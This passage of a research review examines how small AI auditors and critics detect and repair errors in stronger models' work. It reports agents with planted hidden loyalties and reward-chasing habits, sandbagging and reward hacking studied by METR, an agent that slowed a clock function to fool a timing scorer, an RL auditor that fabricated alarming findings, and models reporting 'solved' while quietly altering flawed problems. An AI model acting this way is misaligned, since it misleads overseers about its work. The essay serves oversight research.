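In the follow-up, the researcher gave a further-trained scorer to auditing agents as an optional tool. The agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet, had to discover hidden habits that Anthropic researchers had trained into a 70-billion-parameter model for a test called AuditBench. In an early run, the agents' success rate rose from 48% to 60%, but the overall gain vanished in a larger sample. The results varied by habit:

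- The scorer helped the agents find a habit of chasing reward signals, which they often missed without it.
- It made them worse at finding a secret loyalty, which they usually found without it.
- It gave no clear benefit on two habits that were absent from its training data.

The agents mostly used the scorer to confirm what they already suspected. In 98% of the calls they made by choice, the agents had it rate an answer they had just drawn out with their own question. The scorer did not save money, because Sonnet accounted for at least 97% of the cost and the agents needed as many rounds of questions as before. Telling them to use the scorer early raised the cost per audit by about 17%.

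A larger project had more success with a small auditor that carries out the whole investigation itself. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to question other models and find behaviours planted in their instructions. On new cases, it scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Its skill also transferred to the models in AuditBench, whose behaviours come from training instead of instructions.

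When Rosu and Wang based the reward on a separate score for each investigation, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They got better results when the reward came from a judge that compared two investigations of the same model. Half of the training in their best version used models with no hidden problems, and they found that including such cases was necessary to keep false alarms low. An auditor trained only on models with hidden problems is never rewarded for reporting that it found nothing.

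### Does having the evidence in view explain these results?

One possible explanation is that weak auditors do well when they are given both the rule and the evidence, and badly when they have to work out the worker's intentions, the context or missing knowledge. MiniCheck and M-GATE fit this pattern. But the two tests differ in many other ways, including how difficult their designers meant them to be, so the contrast is weak evidence for this explanation.

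METR made a more controlled comparison by hiding the agents' reasoning from the auditors. Detection of sandbagging became clearly worse, while detection of reward hacking hardly changed. This fits the explanation that cheating usually leaves evidence in an agent's code, while a deliberate mistake can look just like an honest one. However, few of the reward-hacking transcripts had visible reasoning to hide. METR also labeled agents as sandbagging if they only reasoned about whether to underperform. Hiding the reasoning removes the only sign of that, so the labeling accounts for part of the drop in sandbagging detection.

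METR also rewrote the reasoning to make it harder to follow. Some versions were vague, some switched between languages and some included irrelevant remarks about things like the agent's cat. The auditors did about as well as before. They seem to need the evidence to be present, but can use it even when it is presented messily. Severe sandbagging may leave no such evidence, and METR warns that it may be impossible for any reader to detect from a single transcript.

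An auditor can still miss problems when the evidence is in view. In one MALT transcript, an agent had to make a program run faster. It replaced the computer's clock function with one that ran a thousand times too slowly, so that the scorer would measure a much shorter time. A comment in the code described this effect, and METR's prompt listed this kind of tampering as cheating. The auditor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. GPT-4o likewise missed many errors in the experiments by Srivatsa and colleagues, even with a correct solution to consult.

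How much reasoning the verdict requires also seems to matter. Small fact-checkers do worse on claims that require several steps, even though they have the whole document. In the Rust case, by contrast, o3 had described its cheating in its own words, and GPT-5 nano only had to recognise the description.

Training can also make up for information that the auditing model isn't given. Haiku 4.5 had no list of the hidden behaviours and had to draw out the evidence by asking questions, but after training it did as well as a larger model. The 2-billion-parameter scorer had no written rule either, and it noticed a difference that Sonnet missed. The unfamiliar security hole showed that the scorer's learning was narrow, so an operator would need to know which faults the training covered.

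Much of this evidence also concerns auditors in general rather than small ones specifically. Both large and small models failed on M-GATE, so it does not show that missing knowledge hurts weak auditors more. A direct test would give a small and a large auditor the same transcripts, with and without the agents' reasoning, and measure whether removing the reasoning hurts the small one's performance more. METR's transcripts and the two GPT-5 models would be enough for this test.

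## Experiments that measure finding and fixing separately

An answer can still be wrong after an audit because the auditor missed the error, the auditor flagged the wrong place, or the repair failed. Accuracy after the audit does not show which of these happened, so some researchers supply the result of one stage and measure the next. For example, they tell a model which step is wrong and count how often it reaches the right answer. Most of these experiments use the same model as worker, auditor and repairer, which limits what they can show about a small auditor working with a strong repairer.

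### Recognising a flaw without describing it

The finding that models recognise more flaws than they describe comes from an experiment on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained each of five models to do several tasks. Given a passage and a question about it, the model wrote a short summary. It also judged whether a summary was flawed, wrote critiques naming a flaw, and rewrote summaries in response to critiques. In one example, the passage is about a king called Minecraft Steve, and the summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom. The model's critique is that the setting is a video game, and the rewritten summary adds this.

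The same model learned every task, so differences in capability between models cannot explain a gap between its scores. The models were better at judging whether their summaries were flawed than at writing critiques of them, and the gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the models probably know about flaws they do not articulate. A more modest explanation is that a yes-or-no judgement can rest on general signs of poor work, such as vague wording, while a critique has to identify a particular fault. A model could then correctly judge a summary flawed without having detected any specific flaw in it.

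The critiques still helped people. OpenAI reports that readers spotted the intended flaw in deliberately misleading summaries 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. Larger models also improved their own summaries using their critiques, but small models did not. Each model used critiques it had written itself, so the small models' critiques may have been too poor to help anyone, or the small models may have been unable to act on good ones. Only poor critiques would be a problem for a small auditor with a strong repairer.

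All five models are older than ChatGPT. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) reports almost the reverse gap in newer models. Fifteen models read pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. On one of the four test sets, the evidence they cited from the faulty note included the sentence with the error 69% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. But most of the models tended to report an error in both notes of a pair. In about 70% of the pairs where they did this, they had cited the correct sentence in the faulty note. Such an auditor would score well on localisation, but its flags would be weak evidence that a note contains an error.

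### Correcting an error at a known location

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues measured finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle from PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model at the time. For four kinds, people marked the first mistake and agreed almost perfectly on where it was. For the fifth, matching brackets, a program did most of the marking.

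The mistakes were often simple. In one solution, the model dropped "hypochlorite" halfway through sorting four words alphabetically, although its final answer was right. Five models looked for the marked mistakes. GPT-4 did best, with 53% of its answers correct, while PaLM 2 Unicorn reached 25% and GPT-3.5 reached 15%.

To test repair, the researchers gave PaLM 2 Unicorn the true location through a procedure called backtracking:

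1. The worker writes a solution, always choosing the most likely next words.
2. The system deletes the first wrong step and everything after it.
3. The worker writes the deleted step again, this time with some randomness. The new step is often identical to the old one, so the system allows up to eight tries to get a different one.
4. The worker completes the solution from the new step, again choosing the most likely words.

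Nobody explains the mistake to the worker. In the coat problem, the system would keep steps 1 and 2 and have the worker write step 3 again. The table compares the mistake's true location with a randomly chosen one.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 24% | 12% | 11% | 16% |
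| Tracking swapped objects | 44% | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% | 11% | 13% |
| Arithmetic | 18% | 11% | 0% | 9% |
| Matching brackets | 18% | 5% | 7% | 16% |

The model fixed considerably more answers when given the true error location than when given a random one, so the gains did not come merely from trying again. Still, "can correct them" is generous, because on every task more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

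The system also rewrote right answers that contained a wrong step, and made some of them wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a worker that tracks swapped objects correctly 50% of the time would improve to 68.6%, while one that is right 99% of the time would fall to 92.8%. The second figure is rough, because the damage rate comes from three of 45 solutions, and a very good worker would probably reach fewer right answers through a wrong step.

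Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, find it unsurprising that backtracking works. Continuing from a correct beginning takes the same abilities as solving the whole problem. The error's location only marks how much of the worker's solution is safe to keep.

In this experiment, people did the auditing and the worker did the repairs. It therefore measures how much a worker from 2023 gains from an auditor that makes almost no mistakes but reports only where the error is. A worker that is better at repairs might gain more from the same report.

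### Correcting an error without detecting it

The difference between detection and repair can also go in the opposite direction. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 school mathematics problems and kept the solutions each got wrong. In separate requests, each model judged whether its own solution was correct, tried to correct it, and tried again using its own hint about where the error was. Each model also completed up to three rounds of checking its solution and solving the problem again.

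| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Detected | 17 (56.7%) | 137 (81.5%) | 15 (10.1%) |
| Corrected without a hint | 5 (16.7%) | 45 (26.8%) | 43 (29.1%) |
| Corrected with its own hint | 8 (26.7%) | 26 (15.5%) | 19 (12.8%) |
| Corrected over three rounds | 6 (20.0%) | 114 (67.9%) | 90 (60.8%) |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 errors but detected only 15, so it must have corrected at least 28 solutions that it had called correct when asked. It probably solved the problems afresh. A request to check each step and correct any errors makes the model work through the problem again, and the new answer may be correct even if the model noticed no error in the old one. On the coat problem, a worker might read "the reduced price" correctly the second time and answer £151.20 without commenting on step 3.

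GPT-3.5 showed the opposite gap. It detected 137 errors and corrected 45, leaving at least 92 of the detected errors uncorrected. But Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5 may just have flagged solutions more readily than Haiku.

Re-solving can also make right answers wrong, and Li does not report how many changed this way. If asking Haiku to check and correct its work had spoiled more than about 12% of its 352 right answers, the losses would have outnumbered the 43 corrections. Letting Haiku rewrite only the solutions it had flagged would have protected most right answers if it rarely flagged them by mistake, but it could have corrected at most 15 wrong ones.

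Li also proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder for them to correct. This fits the finding in *Variation in Verification* that stronger workers leave fewer surface faults, but Li's evidence is weak. DeepSeek corrected 5 of 30 errors, a rate too uncertain to distinguish from the other two models' rates. The models classified their own errors, and the published percentages are consistent with only eight or nine errors per model.

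When the repairer solves the problem again from scratch, the auditor's explanation matters less than its choice of which answers to send. A repairer more capable than the worker has a better chance of getting the new attempt right. None of Li's three models was paired with a more capable repairer, and all three are much less capable than current models.

### Why a wrong location can do harm

GPT-3.5 and Haiku corrected errors less often when given the hints in Li's experiment, whereas true error locations improved correction in Tyen's. DeepSeek corrected eight errors with Li's hints and five without, too few to show an effect either way, although Li writes that the hints hurt all three models.

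If the auditor correctly locates the error, the worker keeps only the correct steps before it. If the auditor names a later step, the worker keeps the error too. For example, if an auditor flags step 4 of the coat solution, the worker keeps the £20 discount from step 3, subtracts it from £160 again and gets the same £140. Naming a step that is too early does less damage, because the worker discards the error along with some correct work. Srivatsa and colleagues found that when the worker has misread the question, auditors tend to name a step well after the mistake.

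A hint may also lead a model to concentrate on the named step instead of rechecking the whole solution. Li did not test hints from people, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of wrong locations in the hints from the effect of having any hint.

Tyen and colleagues estimated how accurately an auditor must locate mistakes by simulating auditors that named the right step a fixed share of the time and a wrong one otherwise. On most tasks, the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers made wrong once the auditor was right about 60–70% of the time. That threshold applies to a worker that is right half the time. A better worker needs a more accurate auditor because it has more right answers to lose.

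The researchers also trained an auditor, PaLM 2 Otter, which is much smaller than PaLM 2 Unicorn. They trained it to find mistakes in four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each task had been the test. Otter beat Unicorn, which had only a few examples in its prompt, on four of the five tasks. But Otter's best score was 38%, far below what backtracking seemed to need.

Newer models locate errors better. For about two-thirds of the wrong olympiad solutions in *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 rejected the solution and located its first error. Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Each model wrote its solution in numbered steps. An outside check with access to the right answer then told the model whether its solution was wrong. If it was, the model named its first mistake and continued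 from the step before it. The models located errors more reliably in numbered steps than in ordinary continuous reasoning, and the advantage grew with model size.

The procedure raised accuracy by 20–40% over ordinary reasoning. Some of that gain doesn't require skill at finding errors, because the outside check let the model keep trying until it was right or ran out of attempts, which helps a lot on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy still rose overall when the models had to check their own answers, while other self-correction methods could break more answers than they fixed.

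This is the closest thing to a repeat of Tyen's experiment on newer models, and it weakens the claim that models cannot find their own errors. There seems to be no comparable test on the strongest models of 2026. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) still cites the 2023 result to support the claim that finding the error is the main obstacle, and its own experiments start from errors whose location the researchers already know.

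Approximate locations from another model may also help. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model corrected 16.9% of its wrong answers when told only that they were wrong. It corrected 19.9% when a trained 8-billion-parameter detector also marked suspicious words, and 19.1% when the detector marked whole steps. The gain is small, but in the opposite direction from Li's result. A trained detector may locate errors better than an untrained model examining its own work, and marks in the text still let the correcting model look for errors elsewhere.

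### Detected errors that stay wrong

A model may be unable to fix an error even when an auditor flags it correctly. *RAudit* tested five worker models on questions about cause and effect, many of which invite the mistake of treating a correlation as proof of a cause. The auditor, usually GPT-4o, had no access to the right answers and checked only whether a worker's steps supported its conclusion. The audits detected 77–91% of the errors, depending on the worker, but about half of the detected errors remained uncorrected. The workers also abandoned 21–32% of their right answers.

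The proposed explanation is that a model can recognise a type of causal mistake without being able to construct the correct argument. The mathematics part of the same study shows that repair is easier when the worker has already written down the right answer. The researchers gave each worker a wrong hint that appeared to come from the user. One worker calculated 20 + 25 = 45 and then answered 50 to agree with the hint. The auditor pointed out the contradiction, and the worker changed its answer to 45. With the firmer of two audit styles, this kind of feedback raised every model's accuracy, by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points.

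An auditor that checks only for consistency finds no error in a wrong argument that is consistent. In 51 of the causal cases, every model stayed wrong under every form of audit, and the reasoning looked sound.

The figure of one half is less reliable than it looks, because the published rates are inconsistent with the reported change in accuracy. GPT-4o initially answered 52% of the causal questions correctly. If the audit detected 83% of its errors, and GPT-4o corrected 52% of those and abandoned 22% of its right answers, its accuracy should have risen by about 9 points, but it reportedly fell by 2.2. The workers are also older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

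Repairs can also fail because a model repeats its own mistake. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to train three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters not to do this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained the models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions, they inserted wrong steps and followed each with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The training rewarded the models for producing that phrase and the right step, but not the wrong step.

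The models learned to handle the planted errors much better than natural ones, which came from versions trained only on correct solutions:

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

In the last case, where recognition held up best, the model corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original wrong step a quarter of the time.

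The planted errors in multiplication were realistic, so a lack of realism does not explain the drop. For at least 95% of a sample of each model's natural errors, the program that planted errors could produce exactly the same wrong step. But planted errors land at random places, where the model would probably have got the step right, while natural errors occur where the model gives the wrong step the highest probability. A second try from the same position therefore tends to repeat a natural error. PaLM 2 Unicorn behaved similarly when it needed several tries to write a different step. These results come from very small models on narrow tasks, but they suggest that if an auditor is trained on planted errors, its recall on more of them may overstate its recall on natural errors.

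A repairer that is a different model from the worker may not give the highest probability to the same wrong step as the worker did. Experiments with one model in every role may therefore understate what a strong repairer can do with a good flag. They provide less evidence about whether a weak auditor can supply one, because people marked most of the errors in Tyen's experiment and each of Li's models examined mistakes from a worker exactly as capable as itself. A weak auditor may be unable to detect a strong worker's errors, which would leave even a strong repairer with no flag to act on.

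### Noticing a flaw without reporting it

A model can also notice a flaw and leave it out of its verdict. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was valid, and the researchers had made the other physically impossible by changing a single value or assumption. The model had to end its reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions did not mention that a problem might be flawed.

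In one impossible problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. The loads must lift the beam's left end by about 3.5 millimetres, but the problem includes a gauge reading that shows the end moving down. GPT-6 Astra reported that it could not solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, ignored it, calculated the answers for a beam that lifts, and reported "solved".

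Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. AI raters judged that all 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 of the replies answered a corrected version of the problem. An engineer who read the whole reply would learn about the change, but software that read only the status would miss it. Five of the 11 replies mentioned the correction only in the prose, outside the part meant for software. Eight of the 12 failures involved the same type of beam problem, so the pattern may be less common elsewhere.

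Other models failed differently. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, often made the check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Across all 14 models, better solvers generally rejected more of the impossible problems, but there were exceptions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 separate valid problems and rejected only 7 of the 30 impossible ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

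Yang and Wang then replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. They still gave no instruction to look for flaws.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, "cannot solve" | Rejected, "flawed" | Valid problems solved, "cannot solve" | Solved, "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
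| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The original form of the reply had therefore caused some of the failures to reject impossible problems. The new form may also have prompted the models to check more carefully, since Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier failures. Three of the four models solved fewer valid problems with the new form. The results also vary between runs. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three earlier runs with the original form, compared with 12 in this one.

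These models were solving problems, not auditing, but an auditor's verdict may lose information in the same way. An auditor that can answer only "correct" or "incorrect" has no clear way to report that the task itself is faulty.

*One Scale, Four Texts* (Rovai and Rovai, 2026) studied a task closer to auditing, in which models applied published rules for grading diabetic eye disease. The rules have defects. Under the English text, for example, an eye whose only finding is a hard exudate (a fatty deposit) outside the central retina fits no grade of retinopathy. Other eyes fit two grades at once. The models could answer "none" or "several", so a model that gave one of these eyes a single grade was silently repairing the rules. The table shows how many of 40 defective cases each model repaired in this way when told to apply the text exactly as written, and when told to act as an experienced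 grader.

| Model | Reasoning before answering | Repaired, "exactly as written" | Repaired, "experienced grader" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | No | 34 | 34 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Yes | 12 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 37 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 11 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 6 | 13 |

A single grade does not prove that the model noticed the defect. Without reasoning, it may have picked the nearest grade and never checked whether the rule applied. The engineering replies, by contrast, stated the flaw. The practical result is similar, because the person who wrote the rules does not learn about the problem.

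This is one of the few results here that directly compare small current models with large ones. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, repaired most of the defects even when it reasoned first and was told to read literally. In that setting it correctly graded 44 of the 45 cases without a defect, so a test with only well-defined cases would have missed the weakness. A small auditor that fills a gap in the rules the same way the worker did will approve the worker's grade.

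## Experiments that pair a small auditor with a stronger repairer

In some experiments, a small model audits the work and a larger one repairs it, and researchers then measure the quality of the result. In most of these experiments, the larger model also produced the original answer, so it revises its own work after reading the small model's report.

### Training an auditor on the repairer's results

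*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment of this kind, trained a model with 770 million parameters to criticise the answers of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The critic first learned to imitate example critiques. Then it criticised GPT-3's answers, GPT-3 revised them, and the critic earned a reward based on how closely the revised answer matched a reference. Nobody scored the critique itself, and GPT-3 stayed the same throughout.

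One task was to put a list of words in alphabetical order, and a program wrote the example critiques for it, such as "The word mug is missing."

| Feedback to GPT-3 | Lists in the right order |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7% |
| "Improve the answer" | 65.9% |
| Critic after imitation only | 38.9% |
| Critic after both stages | 66.1% |
| Correct critique | 75.9% |

After the first stage, the critic must have led GPT-3 to spoil at least 39% of the lists it had sorted correctly, probably because the program's planted errors were unlike GPT-3's own. The second stage fixed the critic, but the result was hardly better than telling GPT-3 to improve every answer. These totals combine successful and harmful repairs, so they don't show how often the finished critic led to harmful ones.

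The critic helped more with plans for everyday tasks, such as putting soap in a dishwasher. The revised plans scored 22.1 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference plans, compared with 15.8 when GPT-3 was told to "Improve the answer". Critiques written by people raised the score to 40.7, so GPT-3 was able to use much better feedback than the small critic gave it.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, using a method called CTRL. Their critic, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, first learned from critiques written with the help of test results. In the second stage, it wrote several critiques of the same program. An unchanged copy of Qwen2.5-Coder revised the program in response to each critique, and the critique earned a reward if the revision passed every test.

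The researchers then paired the critic with GPT-4o. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, GPT-4o solved 20.6% unaided and Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.9%, so the critic was the weaker programmer. The published repair figures are shares of all programs, and the table converts them to shares of the wrong programs and of the right programs.

| Critic, with GPT-4o as repairer | Problems solved | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
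|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | | |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.2% | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% | 3% | 9% |
| CTRL | 23.0% | 6% | 12% |
| CTRL, five rounds | 25.5% | 10% | 15% |

With the trained critic's feedback, GPT-4o broke slightly more correct programs than it did with its own, but it also fixed about twice as many wrong ones. Five rounds with the untrained critic gave much worse results, with 31% of the correct programs broken.

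One round with the trained critic added about 1 point on a second test set and 0.2 points on a third. The untrained critic added 3 points on the second set. Neither set provides much evidence about weak auditors, because Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4o solve about the same share of the problems in both.

As in RL4F, the second stage of training helped mainly by reducing harmful repairs. When Qwen2.5-Coder repaired its own programs using critiques from the first stage, it broke 38% of the correct ones, compared with 11% after the second stage. This reduction accounted for about two-thirds of the accuracy that the second stage added.

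Rewarding a critic for the final result gives it credit even when the repairer would have succeeded without it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes rewarding a critique only if the weakness it identifies is real, the repairer acts on the critique, and the relevant part of the answer improves. The method also keeps retraining the critic as the repairer improves, since advice that suited an earlier version of the repairer may no longer help.

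### Small critics for coding agents

An agent may take a hundred steps before anyone can test its work, so a critic that waits for the final answer may be too late. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to intervene earlier. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the record of the agent's work and looks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a command that has already failed. It gives a sentence or two of advice about each error it finds, but does not write code or commands.

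The critics first learned by imitating a teacher model, Claude Opus 4.6. After this stage, the student's critiques were much vaguer than the teacher's. A model that judged 132 critiques rated 67% of the teacher's as specific and pointing in the right direction, compared with 29% of the student's. Another 53% of the student's pointed in the right direction but were vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps. The researchers then trained the 4-billion-parameter critic further on pairs of better and worse critiques.

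The trained critics helped all six agents tested, most of them far larger than the critics. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose by 5.6 to 16 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 14.4 points. The critics are small, but they learned from a model more capable than the agents they advised, so the results do not show that a small model could have worked out the advice on its own.

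The critics had also trained on other tasks from the same collection of software projects. On tasks in seven programming languages they had not trained on, the gains were only 2.6 to 3.6 points. Those tasks may be harder, or the critics may have learned things specific to the Python projects.

### What the auditor hands over

An auditor can give the repairer only a verdict, or it can supply the location of an error, an explanation or a failing test. The backtracking experiment by Tyen and colleagues supplied only the location. Other experiments vary the explanation or supply test results.

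Xie and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on CodeContests, with the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder as worker and repairer.

| Feedback | Problems solved | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | | |
| Its own critique, no tests | 8.4% | 2% | 23% |
| Raw test results | 9.0% | 3% | 17% |
| Its own critique, after seeing test results | 11.8% | 4% | 0% |
| CTRL critique, no tests | 11.8% | 5% | 11% |

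The raw test results helped surprisingly little. They show what went wrong when the program ran, but the repairer still has to work out why. When the model first wrote an explanation of the results, it fixed more programs and broke none. It probably broke none because it had little reason to criticise a program that had passed. The trained critic did equally well overall without running any programs, although its feedback still led to some working programs being broken.

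The quality of the explanation matters too. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson and colleagues asked models to repair programs that failed tests, and varied who explained the failure. Repairs succeeded more often when a stronger model wrote the explanation. GPT-4 also did better with explanations from people than with its own.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of a weak critic's explanation matters. Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) attempted each question 16 times. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) criticised each attempt, and Phi-4 then revised it. In other conditions, Phi-4 revised all 16 attempts using a single critique that Phi-4-mini had written for one of them. The researchers chose this critique at random or, where possible, chose one that had led to a successful repair ("best") or a harmful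 revision ("worst"). The table shows how often at least one of the 16 final answers was right.

| Critique | Graduate-level science | Following detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Worst | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| Random | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Written for that attempt | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Best | 92.4% | 90.9% |

The worst critiques eliminated the benefit of revising on the science questions, but scores on the instruction task still rose by 10 points with the worst critiques, so most of the improvement there may come from writing a second draft. The experiment can't settle this because it had no condition in which Phi-4 revised without a critique.

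None of these experiments compares all four kinds of feedback using the same repairer and the same errors. Test results with an explanation did best in the closest comparison, but there the same model wrote the explanation and made the repair. A small auditor may be able to produce a failing test but not explain it, and a strong repairer may not need the explanation.

### Strong advisers and small repairers

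Other systems pair a small repairer with a stronger auditor. In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained models with at most 13 billion parameters to correct their own mathematical and common-sense reasoning. The models improved notably when a checker based on GPT-4 decided which answers needed correcting, but did less well when they made that decision themselves.

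Anthropic's 2026 pairing of a cheaper executing model with a stronger adviser divides the work in a similar way. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) measured such an arrangement for coding agents, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic for four less capable workers. The critic raises one problem at a time, cites evidence for it, and states in advance what would count as solving it. A second check rejects any of the critic's notes that lack evidence or ask for unnecessary changes. Following the critic's advice is not enough to close a note if the problem remains. In one example, the agent adds the suggested safeguard, but the note stays open because the required test still fails.

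The weakest worker, Qwen3.5-9B, gained 12.4 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on another. On a third set of long engineering jobs, it solved nothing with or without the critic. The larger Qwen3.8-27B improved from 32.4% to 41.3% on those jobs. A strong critic therefore seems most useful to a worker that can carry out the advice but would not have thought of it. Mei and colleagues report that most workers also improved with weaker critics and when they critiqued their own work.

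A small model can also do the repairs if the faults are simple enough. *SLMFix* (Fu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary program, called a validator, as the auditor. The validator checks code for faults such as syntax errors without running it. When it finds one, a 500-million-parameter model rewrites the code. The researchers tested this on specialised languages, including Ansible, which administrators use to set up computers.

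GPT-5.4 mini's Ansible programs passed the validator 25% of the time. The small model's repairs raised this to 92.5%, compared with 37% when GPT-5.4 mini tried to correct itself using the same error messages. In a test with other workers, the small model added an average of about 7 milliseconds per program.

However, a program can pass the validator and still be wrong. The repaired Ansible programs were slightly less similar to the reference programs than the originals were. For SQL, a database language, the researchers also tested whether the programs did their job. GPT-5.4 mini's programs scored 67.6% on these tests both before and after repair, partly because 99% of them already passed the validator, which left the small model little to fix.

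When Fu and colleagues rewarded a small repairer only for passing the validator, it passed 99% of the time, but its programs' similarity to the reference fell to 0.21. When they also rewarded similarity, the pass rate was 94% and the similarity 0.35. A repairer can pass an audit by changing what the program does, and an auditor that checks only grammar will not detect the change.

### A person as the repairer

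People are freer than a model to reject bad feedback, but they do not always do so. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The tasks included judging whether a model was lying and whether an agent's plan was safe. Sampura Research led the work, with co-authors at several universities and the UK AI Security Institute.

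The researchers grouped the answers in threes and took the most common answer in each group. They also recorded whether a model got the same question right on its own. The table shows the results for people who saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason.

| | Without help | With Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

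Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the questions that Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy barely changed. The effect was similar when Gemini split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers. People's accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while their overall accuracy rose by 2 points.

Offering alternatives did not protect people from the model's mistakes. On some lie-detection questions, Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its candidates was right. Even though the candidates appeared in random order, people who picked one of them in these cases chose the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than chance.

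The figures for each kind of help come from separate studies, and it is unclear from the records whether the researchers assigned people at random. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways. The results also depended on how the team processed the data. At first, their software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers on one set of questions because of formatting. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on those questions.

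The drop from 36.7% to 20.6% shows a risk for any auditor that supplies a correction with its flag, since a person may adopt the correction without checking it. The drop does not measure the effect of flags, because the assistants in this study proposed answers and did not audit anyone's work.

Help that points to evidence may work better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for people who check debt cases that a court may decide without hearing from the debtor. The tool pointed reviewers to passages in the case documents. Reviewers who used it made 62% fewer errors about the debt balance and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and they generally worked faster. They also raised fewer false objections and did not seem to miss more real problems.

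A reviewer can check a claim against a cited page in seconds, but few people can verify a model's opinion that another model is lying. This could explain why the citations helped and the opinions did not, although the averages do not show how the court reviewers did when their tool was wrong. Shi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its evidence without its verdict.

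### Three ways to spend the same budget

A budget for extra checking could pay for a small auditor together with some repairs by the strong model, a second attempt by the strong model, or an audit by a strong model. No published experiment seems to compare all three at equal cost, but several compare two of them.

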